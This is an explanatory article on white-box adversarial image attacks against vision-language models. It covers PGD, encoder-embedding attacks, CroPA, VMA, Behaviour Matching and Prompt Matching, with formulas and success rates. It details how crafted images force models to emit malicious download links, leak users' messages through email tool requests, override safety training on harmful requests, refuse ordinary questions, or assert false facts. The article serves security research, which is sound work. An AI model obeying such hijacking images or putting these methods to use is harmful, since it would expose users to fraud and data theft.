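# White-box adversarial image attacks on vision-language models

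## What is an adversarial image, and how does a vision-language model read a picture?

A vision-language model (VLM), also called a multimodal large language model, is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, pull figures out of scanned documents and operate software from screenshots. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered to make a model behave wrongly. The alteration, or perturbation, is often too faint for a person to notice. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and so can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change the answer.

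*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described adversarial images before VLMs existed, in image classifiers, which are networks that give a picture one label from a fixed list. For every picture the researchers tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples", and one figure shows ordinary-looking photographs that the classifier AlexNet labelled "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, but it was never right when the changes were adversarial and roughly a sixteenth as strong. Mathematicians are still studying why classifiers have this weakness, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

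### From pixels to text

Most VLMs combine a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of model designs, still calls this the dominant arrangement. Qwen3-VL, a family of models whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba has released, is a typical example. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives enough detail to follow one picture through the model.

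A photograph 896 pixels wide and 896 high reaches the model as about 2.4 million numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The vision encoder divides the picture into 3,136 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the square shows in the context of the rest of the picture. The connecting network then compresses each block of two by two neighbouring vectors into one, which leaves 784 image vectors, and gives each the same length as the language model's own vectors. The number of image vectors depends on the model's design. The older Qwen2.5-VL uses 14-pixel squares, so it turns the same photograph into 1,024 vectors, by the arithmetic in *VTCBench* (2025).

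The user's question takes fewer steps to process than the image. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a table. The image vectors and the question vectors then enter the language model as one sequence, so the image's content reaches the model by the same route as the user's words. In the notation of *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the encoder $E$ maps the image $x$ to $V = E(x)$, the connector $P$ maps $V$ to $Z = P(V)$, and the language model receives $Z$ joined to the vectors of the question $q$, "exactly as if they were token embeddings". A token's vector must come from the table, but an image vector can take any value that some arrangement of pixels can produce.

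Much of the early attack research used LLaVA, an open model with the same basic design but fewer refinements. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes its parts: CLIP, a vision encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions; a shallow connector; and Vicuna, a conversational language model. Some newer models depart from this design. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three intermediate levels of its encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. The 12-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma 4 family has no vision encoder. Instead, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), a single matrix multiplication turns each 48-pixel square into a vector for the language model.

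Even this model seems to develop something like an encoder. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave it 797 photographs with no caption, with the right caption and with wrong ones, and compared the image vectors layer by layer. Up to layer 12 of 48, the vectors hardly depended on the caption, so the early layers were processing the picture largely independently of the text. The difference in design may not matter much to an attacker who has the weights, since in both designs the output is a differentiable function of the pixels.

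That output comes one token at a time. Having processed the sequence, the language model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, which in Gemma 4 has about 262,000 entries. Suppose the question was "What colour is the car?" The model might give "red" a probability of 0.8 and "The" a probability of 0.1, and spread the rest thinly over everything else. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again for the next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these steps:

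$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

One entry in the vocabulary is the end token. Generation stops when the software picks this token or when the answer reaches any length limit the operator has set. Within that limit, the length of an answer depends on when the end token becomes likely enough to be picked.

The formula assigns a probability to every possible answer, including absurd ones. If the photograph shows a red car, the answer "Visit this website" still has a tiny probability, which varies smoothly with the pixel values. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of that probability, which shows whether to raise or lower each of the 2.4 million pixel values to make the answer more likely. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps and, after each one, brings it back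 within a set distance of the original.

### What is new when the output is text

At worst, a classifier under attack returns a wrong label from its list. A VLM with Gemma 4's vocabulary can produce more than 10<sup>108</sup> sequences of twenty tokens, and other software can act on some of them. Qwen3-VL's training covers function calling, in which the model writes a structured request and other software carries it out, for instance by running a search. The model also locates objects by writing the coordinates of a point or a box on a scale from 0 to 1000, which a program that operates a computer can turn into a click. Sentences, tool requests and coordinates are all sequences of tokens whose probabilities are computed by the same product, so an attacker who can steer one kind of output can try the same method on the others.

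Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Image Hijacks* that if untrusted data can control the text an AI assistant produces, it can also control the assistant's actions. They used the term image hijack for an adversarial image that, at the time of use, makes a VLM behave as the attacker chooses, whatever the user asks.

A classifier's output depends only on the image, but a VLM's answer also depends on the user's question, which the attacker may never see. An adversarial image that works with one question may fail with another, so an attacker who wants it to work reliably has to optimise it against many questions at once.

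Success is also harder to define. When Bailey and colleagues tried to force the model to output a particular sentence, they counted only exact matches as successes, because a garbled web address is useless to a fraudster. When they tried to make it comply with harmful requests, they read the test answers themselves and judged whether each made a reasonable effort to comply. Attack success rates are therefore not directly comparable between studies, or even between different kinds of attack in the same study.

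### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

Security researchers state their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model. One part of it is the goal. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong output, and a targeted attack aims at one that the attacker has chosen. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write both as optimisation problems over the perturbation $\delta$. With $f$ for the model and $L$ for a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from a given text, the untargeted attacker solves

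$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f(x+\delta, q),\, y_{\text{true}}\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

and the targeted attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; L\big(f(x+\delta, q),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

A targeted attack is generally harder than an untargeted one because it has to make the model produce one specific sequence, while an untargeted attack can use whichever wrong output is easiest to cause.

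Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients through the whole model, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Jain and colleagues also describe a gray-box case, in which the attacker has only some components, such as the vision encoder. Of the 65 works whose experiments they tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box, and 9 a mixture.

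Whether an attack is realistic depends a good deal on the attacker's position. Sometimes the attacker is the user. A person who wants a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse can upload any picture and write any text, and needs to deceive only the model. In other cases the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. Bailey and colleagues imagined a personal assistant that can read its owner's private data, browse the web for them and send email. An attacker places a picture on a web page and waits for someone's assistant to load it. The picture might make the assistant recommend a malicious download or email the conversation to the attacker. This attacker does not know what the user will ask and may control only a small part of what the assistant sees. The picture may also have to look harmless, in case a person has to pass it on. The attacker can still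 have white-box access if they know, or correctly guess, which open model the assistant runs on.

### How much of the picture the attacker may change

The most common limit is a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$ (epsilon), which caps how much the perturbation $\delta$ can change any pixel value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Researchers usually give the budget as a number out of 255. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel whose red value is 120 may end up with any red value from 112 to 128, and its green and blue values may each independently move by up to 8. This budget is about 3 per cent of the full range, and a paper that scales pixel values from 0 to 1 would give it as 0.031. Pixel values must also stay within the valid range, so a value of 3 can fall only to 0. Attack programs clip anything that would fall outside, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

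The cap limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change, so the attacker may alter all 2.4 million values in the street photograph at once, each in the most useful direction. The smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record is 1/255, and even that can be enough to change a classifier's output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label GoogLeNet gave a photograph with a perturbation whose size corresponded to that step.

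A budget only roughly measures how visible a perturbation is. It doesn't account for where in the picture the changes fall, and a faint pattern that disappears in foliage may show up against a clear sky. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest stay nearly the same.

Some attackers control only part of what the model sees. Someone who buys an advertisement on a web page, for example, can put anything inside its frame but cannot change the rest of the screenshot that an assistant takes. Researchers represent this with a patch, a square in which the pixels can take any value while everything outside stays the same. The patch has a fixed position if the attacker knows where it will appear. Otherwise, the attack has to work at any position, and Bailey and colleagues trained such moving patches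 by placing them at a new random position each time.

The patch had to be much larger to work when its position varied. In attacks that aimed to make LLaVA produce one particular sentence, a fixed patch of 60 by 60 pixels, about 7 per cent of the picture, succeeded 95 per cent of the time. A moving patch needed 160 by 160 pixels, about half the picture, to reach 98 per cent, and one of 120 by 120 failed every time. A patch that covers half the picture is not very stealthy, though these figures come from a single model and a single training method.

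Finally, a study may set no limit, so the picture can be anything, including coloured noise. This suits an attacker who is also the user.

### Why study attacks that need the weights

Attacks that require a model's weights matter outside the laboratory because many companies release their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models account for a growing share of AI use. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models went from a ninth of all tokens in April to nearly a third among requests sent through the company's own routing service. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites a smaller rise in data from the payments company Ramp. Of the businesses that spend on AI, 6.1 per cent paid for platforms serving open models in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January. The two figures measure different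 things, and Ramp's presumably misses firms that run downloaded models on their own machines. Neither separates models that process images from models that handle only text.

Developers also build on open models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen series. An attacker who lacks a derived model's exact weights still has its parent's. Proprietary products can be exposed in a similar way because, as Jain and colleagues point out, multimodal systems often combine proprietary and open-source parts. The vision encoder is an obvious candidate for reuse. It is usually a small part of the whole (in the largest Gemma 4 model, 550 million of some 31 billion parameters), and it processes the pixels first.

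White-box attacks are also used to test how strong a defence is. A defence that stops an attacker with limited access may only have made harmful images harder to find, and an attacker with gradients can search for them much more effectively. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) tests its defence against white-box attackers for this reason, although the defence itself needs no access to the weights. A successful attack proves that a harmful image exists within the budget, but when an attack fails, a better search might still find one.

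## How is a perturbation computed from the output the attacker wants?

Nearly all white-box attacks on VLMs follow the same procedure. The attacker chooses a target text $y$ and changes the pixels in small steps to minimise the loss $L(x+\delta, q, y)$ while keeping $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Attacks with very different aims often differ only in the loss.

### Scoring the target text

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole target text. That probability is a product with one factor per token, so its logarithm is a sum:

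$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x+\delta,\, q,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss is zero if the model is certain to write the target, and it grows without limit as the probability of any target token approaches zero. Some papers divide the sum by the number of tokens, which changes only the scale.

Attackers score the target text using teacher forcing, a technique from the training of language models. The program appends the target to the question, as if the model had already started writing it, and reads the probability of each target token at its own position. This takes one pass through the model. Letting the model answer freely and comparing its answer with the target would work badly. If the model began with "The car is red", the attacker could learn little from its later tokens about how likely the target's second word would have been after its first. Free generation also makes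 the gradient slow to compute, because the model produces its tokens one after another and the steps cannot run in parallel, as *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Suppose the target is "Visit this website" and each word is one token. At the start, the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "Visit", 0.5 to "this" given "Visit", and 0.9 to "website" given the first two words. The loss is 3.91 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 4.71, and the probability of the whole string is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.9 per cent. The first word accounts for more than four fifths of the loss, so raising its probability can reduce the loss most. Some steps later, the three probabilities might be 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. The loss is then 0.67 and the probability of the string is 51 per cent.

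The 51 per cent figure applies if the software samples each token according to its probability. Many systems always choose the most likely token, and they would write the target every time, because each target token has a probability above one half. If the attacker wants the output to stop after the target text, the target has to include the end token.

### From the loss to the pixels

PGD repeats a short cycle. The program first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, working backwards from the loss through the language model, the connector and the vision encoder. It then moves every value by the same small amount, $\alpha$, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Finally it projects the image back into the budget, which for this kind of budget just means clipping:

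$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps and $\Pi$ is the projection. Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel value with a weak effect on the loss moves as far as one with a strong effect. This suits a separate limit on each value, because changing one value less doesn't allow the others to change more.

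Suppose a pixel's red value is 120, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 1. If raising the value keeps lowering the loss, it goes to 121, then 122, and reaches 128 after eight steps. The ninth step would take it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, which can happen because the other 2.4 million values are changing too. The next step would then lower it to 127.

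Pixel values reach their limits early in a typical run. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, used up to 500 steps of 0.5/255 each. With a budget of 4/255, a value can reach its limit in eight steps, so the rest of the run mostly changes which values are high and which are low.

A fixed step size can make the attack unstable late in the run. Wang, Liu and colleagues plotted the loss for five samples. It fell steadily at first but began to swing after 100 to 200 steps, and the attack alternated between success and failure. They therefore divided the step size by ten every 100 steps. When they tested their own attack on InternVL-2.5, this change raised success from 90 to 100 per cent on the question used for the optimisation.

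During the run, a pixel value can be a fraction, such as 126.4, but image files usually store whole numbers, so Bailey and colleagues rounded the values at the end. Rounding can undo an attack that has only just succeeded. Zhang and colleagues stopped their output-based attack once every target token was the most likely at its position. Because that check used the unrounded image, they counted successes only from the model's answers to the saved file. They also saved the file without lossy compression, at a size that the model's software would not rescale. With a budget of 1/255, each rounded value can only be one lower than the original, unchanged or one higher.

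### Attacking the output or the encoder

The loss described so far is computed on the output tokens. It requires a target text, at least one question, and gradients through the whole model. But it lets the attacker choose any text as the target, including a web address or a tool request that no ordinary picture would prompt.

A second family of attacks leaves the output out of the calculation and works on the vision encoder. The attacker picks a target picture, computes the vectors that the encoder produces for it, and alters the source picture until its vectors are close to those. If the match is good enough, the language model describes the target picture. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, used the mean squared difference between the two embeddings as their loss:

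$$L = \frac{1}{n}\,\big\|E(x+\delta) - E(x_{\text{target}})\big\|_2^2$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $n$ is the number of values in the embedding. In one of their examples, a model described a military tank as an ambulance.

Computing this loss takes little compute because it involves no question and no language model. In the four models that Zini and colleagues tested, the encoder held between 1.6 and 18 per cent of the parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, while an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without succeeding. That failure was not typical, since Wang, Liu and colleagues attacked a larger Qwen2.5-VL through the full model and made it output exact sentences in most of their trials.

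Zini and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs at random with target photographs, ran 50 attack steps on each pair and asked the VLM to describe the perturbed image in one sentence. A second language model judged whether the description fitted the target. With a budget of about 13/255, the attack succeeded on 41 per cent of pairs for Granite-Vision, 26 per cent for FastVLM, 9 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and 2 per cent for Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget raised the success rate to 25 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL but did not raise it for Phi-3.5-Vision. Untargeted attacks, which only push the embedding away from the original, succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time on every model at the smallest budget. The paper does not compare these attacks with random noise of the same size, so some of that 93 per cent may be due to the judge model rather than the attack.

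Zini and colleagues read the 2 per cent as a sign that Phi-3.5-Vision is robust, but it may only mean that their search was weak. Zhang and colleagues ran 500 steps with a similar loss on a larger Qwen2.5-VL and, by a stricter test of success, replaced the content of 33 per cent of pictures at 4/255 and 66 per cent at 8/255. The models and photographs differ, but both rates are far above the 9 per cent that Zini and colleagues found at 13/255. It is also somewhat unclear which method Zini and colleagues ran, because their text names one with signed steps, while their pseudocode steps along the raw gradient.

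An attack's success also depends on which vectors the attacker tries to match. Zhang and colleagues compared the vectors that the language model receives, position by position, so the top left of the altered picture has to match the top left of the target. Qwen3-VL's language model receives four sets of these vectors, one from the encoder's final output and three from its intermediate outputs. With a budget of 4/255, matching only the final set succeeded on 13 per cent of pairs. The full method, which matches all four, succeeded on 38 per cent, but matching only the three intermediate sets succeeded on 50 per cent.

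The same study compared the two families on 469 pairs of photographs. An attack counted as successful only if Qwen3-VL named the target object as the main one, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was there. At 4/255, the embedding loss succeeded on 38 per cent of pairs and the output loss on about 24 per cent. At 16/255, the embedding loss reached 72 per cent, while the output loss remained at about 24 per cent.

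The output loss did slightly better on the one question used to optimise the perturbation, which asked for the main object. It did badly at making the model deny that the original object was present, and it had no term penalising traces of that object. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the output loss, though, because the attack used only one question and an attacker could have included the others in the loss. The attack also stopped as soon as the target object's name became the most likely answer, so a larger budget could make little difference.

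Even successful embedding attacks leave traces of the original image. In one example, an attack perturbed an image of a dog on sunlit stone steps with a tabby cat as the target, and Qwen3-VL described a tabby cat lying on the steps.

The embedding loss is limited mainly because it makes the model see a different picture, and few pictures would make a model write a particular sentence. Bailey and colleagues informally tried to remove this limitation by bringing an image's embedding close to that of a written instruction. Like another group before them, they could not get close enough to change the model's behaviour much, because image vectors and text vectors occupy different regions of the embedding space (the modality gap). Apart from speed, the main advantage of the embedding loss is that an attacker needs only an encoder, so many attempts on closed models start from a public encoder.

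### One image for many questions

Wang, Liu and colleagues used PGD with a single question to perturb images so that InternVL-2.5 would reply "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." They counted only exact matches as successes. The images worked 80 per cent of the time with the original question, 23 per cent with a rewording and 1 per cent with an unrelated question.

The standard remedy is to add up, or average, the loss over a set of questions $q_1, \dots, q_k$:

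$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} L(x+\delta,\, q_i,\, y) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Suppose brightening one pixel lowers the loss by 0.3 for one question but raises it by 0.2 for each of two others. An attack on the first question alone brightens the pixel, but an attack on all three darkens it, because brightening it would raise the total loss by 0.1. The perturbation accumulates changes that help with most of the questions, since those that help with only one tend to cancel out. If the set of questions is varied enough, the perturbation also works on questions outside it.

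Bailey and colleagues based their method, Behaviour Matching, on this sum. They drew on a public collection of 52,000 instructions and tested the images on 1,000 others. Each image took up to twelve hours of processor time.

Far fewer questions can be enough for a simpler target. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to make three VLMs of the time answer "unknown" to everything, with a budget of 16/255 and sets of 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 prompts. Most of the gain came from going from one prompt to five, and using more than ten added little.

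Their own method, CroPA, gets more out of each prompt. While the image changes to make the target likelier, the program also alters the embeddings of the prompts to make it less likely:

$$\min_{\delta_v} \max_{\delta_t} \; L(x+\delta_v,\, q+\delta_t,\, y)$$

The image perturbation $\delta_v$ therefore has to succeed against a prompt perturbed to counteract it. The attacker discards the prompt perturbation $\delta_t$ after the optimisation. CroPA had the best overall success at every size of prompt set. Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, repeated the experiments and confirmed both this and the early levelling-off. They also reported that CroPA took more than six hours for 50 images on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor.

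The variety of prompts probably matters more than their number. When Wang, Liu and colleagues added two rewordings of the original question to their PGD attack, success on unrelated questions rose only from 1 to 12 per cent. The CroPA experiments used more varied prompts, covering classification, captioning and several kinds of question. Adding questions also makes the optimisation harder, because one perturbation has to satisfy them all. The attack that *Attention Hijacking* is named after adds a second loss term that pushes the language model to attend more to the image than to the question. Its success rate on unrelated questions was 96 per cent with one question in the optimisation and nearly 100 per cent with three, but fell to 92 per cent with six.

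### The Vision-language model Manipulation Attack

*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang et al., NeurIPS 2025) reported that PGD failed to force exact outputs from LLaVA on random pairs of images and prompts. The paper attributes this to the long chain of token predictions, in which small errors build up, and to the abrupt clipping at the edge of the perturbation budget. Its alternative, the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA), also tries to maximize the probability of the target text but changes the search in two ways.

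The first change replaces the signed step with Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. For each pixel value, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient $g_k$ and another of its square:

$$m_k = \beta_1 m_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_k, \qquad v_k = \beta_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_k^2$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly older gradients lose weight in the averages. Apart from a correction for the first few steps, each step is proportional to $m_k / \sqrt{v_k}$. The numerator keeps a value moving in a consistent direction, and the denominator shortens the step where gradients are erratic. The paper calls the two averages first-order and second-order momentum. "Second-order" refers to squared gradients, and the attack computes no second derivatives.

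The second change removes the clipping. VMA writes each pixel value as a smooth function of an unrestricted variable $z$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x_{\text{low}} + \sigma(z)\,(x_{\text{high}} - x_{\text{low}})$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, and $x_{\text{low}}$ and $x_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest values the budget allows. For the pixel at 120 with a budget of 8, these are 112 and 128. Setting $z = 0$ gives 120, $z = 2$ gives about 126 and $z = 5$ gives just under 128. The program can set $z$ to any value and the pixel stays within the budget.

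Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the two changes on Phi-3, separately and together. With neither change, 71 per cent of attacks succeeded, after 104 steps on average. The smooth function alone raised the success rate to 79 per cent and cut the average to 71 steps. Adam's averages alone gave 88 per cent and 45 steps, and both changes together gave 96 per cent and 26 steps.

The main test combined five prompts, ten images and ten target texts on each of four models. VMA succeeded about 94 per cent of the time on LLaVA and 89 to 90 per cent on Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL. Bailey and colleagues had already forced a model to output a chosen sentence word for word, so the VMA paper overstates its novelty in claiming to be the first to show that an imperceptible perturbation can control every token of a VLM's output. VMA does add a faster search and a wide range of uses, since an attacker can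 turn many aims into a target text. The table shows the range of success across the four models, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Aim | Target text | Unaltered image | Budget of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny that a visible object is there | A denial | 0–7% | 99–100% |
| Comply with a harmful request | A compliant opening | 1–43% | 88–100% |
| Refuse an ordinary question | A refusal | 0–1% | 88–97% |
| State a person's private details | The details | 0% | 71–99% |
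| Fail to describe a painting | Random tokens | 0% | 78–90% |

The fourth row is less alarming than it looks because the attacker needs the target text to compute the loss, and so must already have any details the model "reveals".

A later test gave more mixed results. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared their own attack with VMA and PGD, using a budget of 16/255 and five targets of up to 17 words, and counted only exact matches as successes. On one set of images, VMA succeeded in 99 per cent of trials on LLaVA-1.5 and 86 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL, against 69 and 27 per cent for PGD. On a second set, VMA still led on LLaVA-1.5, but PGD did better on the other three models, with 92 per cent against 45 per cent on InternVL-2.5. These figures may understate VMA, because researchers have little reason to tune a competing method, but they still show that PGD can make LLaVA produce exact sentences.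 VMA's images never succeeded more than 9 per cent of the time on questions unrelated to the one they were made for.

Longer targets are harder to produce, as the VMA paper acknowledges, because every additional token is another chance to fail. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured this for their own attack by trying to make InternVL-2.5 output lists of random words. When asked the question used in the optimisation, the model reproduced the list exactly more than 90 per cent of the time for lists of up to 60 words, and less often as the lists grew to 100.

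## Can one image make a model produce whatever the attacker chose?

An attacker who has a model's weights can almost always find an image that makes it produce a fixed sentence. Bailey and colleagues trained an image that made LLaVA answer almost any request with the same invitation to download a guide from a malicious website. They had less success when the aim was harder to specify, such as making the model treat a false statement as true. Later researchers have tried to change only the slant of an answer while keeping it relevant.

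### Behaviour Matching

Behaviour Matching minimises the summed loss over a large set $C$ of user inputs, where a rule $B$ gives the target $B(c)$ for each input $c$. If the attacker wants the model to output a fixed sentence, $B(c)$ is that sentence for every input. If the attacker wants the user's private words, $B(c)$ is a request to an email tool with $c$ copied into the message. This second target differs for every input, so the image has to make the model reproduce a template exactly and insert $c$ correctly.

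The experiments used a version of LLaVA that combines CLIP with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a language model that Meta developed and trained to refuse harmful requests. The 52,000 training instructions came from Alpaca, a public collection generated by an OpenAI model. Bailey and colleagues used another 100 instructions to pick the best version of each image, then tested it on 1,000 others. For the fixed sentence, the model's output had to match exactly. The leak counted as a success only if the tool request was valid and its message contained everything the user had typed, so a reply that changed the tool's name failed.

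The table gives the success rates. The false fact in the last column needed a different kind of target, which the part on Prompt Matching explains.

| Limit on the change | Fixed sentence | Leak of the user's words | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| 64/255 | – | – | 70% |
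| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The success rate for the fixed sentence rises from zero to 94 per cent as the budget grows from 2/255 to 4/255. Exact matching probably exaggerates the jump, since an image that produced most of the sentence every time would still score zero. The drop in the leak column from 80 to 73 per cent must come from the search for an image. Any image within a budget of 4/255 is also within 8/255, so the best possible image cannot get worse as the budget grows.

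When the attacker controlled only a patch, leaking the user's words also took more space than forcing the fixed sentence. A patch 60 pixels a side, kept in one place, was large enough to force the sentence but leaked the user's words only 4 per cent of the time. The leak succeeded 79 per cent of the time at 80 pixels a side and 92 per cent at 100. When the patch's position varied, the leak succeeded only 36 per cent of the time even at 200 pixels a side, about four fifths of the picture.

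Unlike the other images, the moving patches contained legible words from the target sentence, such as "malware" and "download", along with a downward arrow and something like the Windows logo. Bailey and colleagues suggest this is because a patch with no fixed position cannot exploit quirks of particular places in the input, and has to rely on features that the model interprets the same way anywhere.

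Most of these results started from one photograph of the Eiffel Tower. To check whether the photograph mattered, the group repeated the leak at a budget of 32/255 with five random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each picture, they also replaced the email request with a template of four random dictionary words around the user's text. Success averaged 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. This is good evidence that the attack does not depend on a particular picture or template wording, at least at that budget.

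The 1,000 test inputs are Alpaca instructions, which are text tasks that make sense without a picture, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the attack works when users ask about the picture. The fixed-sentence figures also come from a single sentence, whereas Wang and colleagues tried five in *Attention Hijacking*.

Behaviour Matching also overrode the model's safety training for most of the harmful requests tested, at every perturbation budget from 4/255 upwards. The images failed on models that weren't used to train them. Noise or JPEG compression weakened many of the images, though moving patches remained largely effective.

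### Would text have worked as well?

Bailey and colleagues ran the same attacks with text for comparison. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the leading text attack at the time, which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the target output likely when appended to the user's message. With 32 tokens, GCG produced the fixed sentence 13.5 per cent of the time and never leaked the user's words. An image at 8/255 produced the sentence 99 per cent of the time and leaked the user's words 73 per cent of the time. A reader would also notice the GCG strings because they were gibberish, while the images still looked like photographs.

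The gap on the fixed sentence is partly due to the strict scoring. Most of the GCG replies contained the target sentence followed by a few wrong tokens, and on average a reply was about 12 single-character edits away from the target. Such a reply might still serve a fraudster if the web address in it is correct. GCG failed at the leak even under looser scoring, because the replies were about 94 edits away and often included the name of the email tool but not a properly completed request.

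The number of tokens may also have favoured the image. The group chose 32 because, they say, LLaVA turns a picture into 32 tokens. But an encoder that divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 14-pixel squares produces 256 vectors, and the patch sizes in the study imply a picture of that size. If the connector passed them all on, the image had eight times as many positions, and each of its vectors could vary continuously. The experiment still shows that images were the stronger route in practice, since any image gives an attacker all those positions. It doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from images being continuous.

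### Prompt Matching

Some behaviours are hard to spell out as examples. Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer as though the Eiffel Tower had just moved to Rome. Writing a suitable reply to each of 52,000 inputs would be laborious, but one sentence of instruction describes the behaviour completely. Prompt Matching uses that instruction to generate the targets. The attacker places the instruction $p$ in front of each input, gives the model an ordinary picture $I$, and records the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token. The image then has to bring about the same probabilities when the instruction is absent:

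$$M(\hat{x},\, c) \approx M(I,\, p + c) \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

Here $M$ stands for the model's output probabilities and $p + c$ for the instruction followed by the input. The loss compares the two sets of probabilities at each position $t$ in the reply:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \sum_{v} P_t(v)\, \log p_t(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary, $P_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ with the written instruction, and $p_t(v)$ is its probability with the image. If the target is a plain text, $P_t$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for all the others, and the formula becomes the ordinary loss on a target text. Researchers call such all-or-nothing targets hard and graded ones soft.

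Soft targets matter here because the instruction leaves most replies unchanged. The model will answer "Washington" when asked for the capital of the United States, with or without the sentence about Rome. A hard target for that question contains no trace of the instruction, so training on it adds no information about the Eiffel Tower to the image. The instruction may still slightly change the probabilities behind the answer, and the soft target preserves that difference.

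Suppose the model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.95 and "Rome" 0.001 without the instruction, and 0.90 and 0.02 with it. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's raw score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, is the current probability minus the target probability. A hard target gives "Rome" a probability of 0, so the gradient is 0.001 − 0 = 0.001 and the attack pushes "Rome" down slightly. A soft target gives it 0.02, so the gradient is 0.001 − 0.02 = −0.019 and the attack pushes "Rome" up, 19 times as strongly. An input unrelated to Paris therefore still helps to train the image. Bailey and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same advantage in distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's probabilities.

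The researchers added 30,000 inputs to the Alpaca set, all variations on a request to repeat the previous sentence. These presumably help because the right reply depends heavily on the hidden instruction. The test had 20 questions whose answers depend on the tower's location, and the researchers graded the replies by hand.

The written instruction produced answers consistent with Rome on all 20 questions. An image with no limit on its pixels did so on 17, one limited to 32/255 on 8, and one limited to 16/255 on 2. Each question is worth five percentage points, so the 5 and 10 per cent in the table differ by a single answer. The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 80 per cent for all attack types, but the false-fact attack reached that only with no limit on the pixels. Such an image can look like anything, so it is poorly suited to deceiving someone who has to pass it on.

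Where the attack worked, it could change answers that the attacker had not scripted. When asked which river runs beside the Eiffel Tower, the model named the Tiber, although no training target contained that answer. The image had taken the place of an instruction that put the tower in Rome, and the model supplied the river from what it had already learned about the city.

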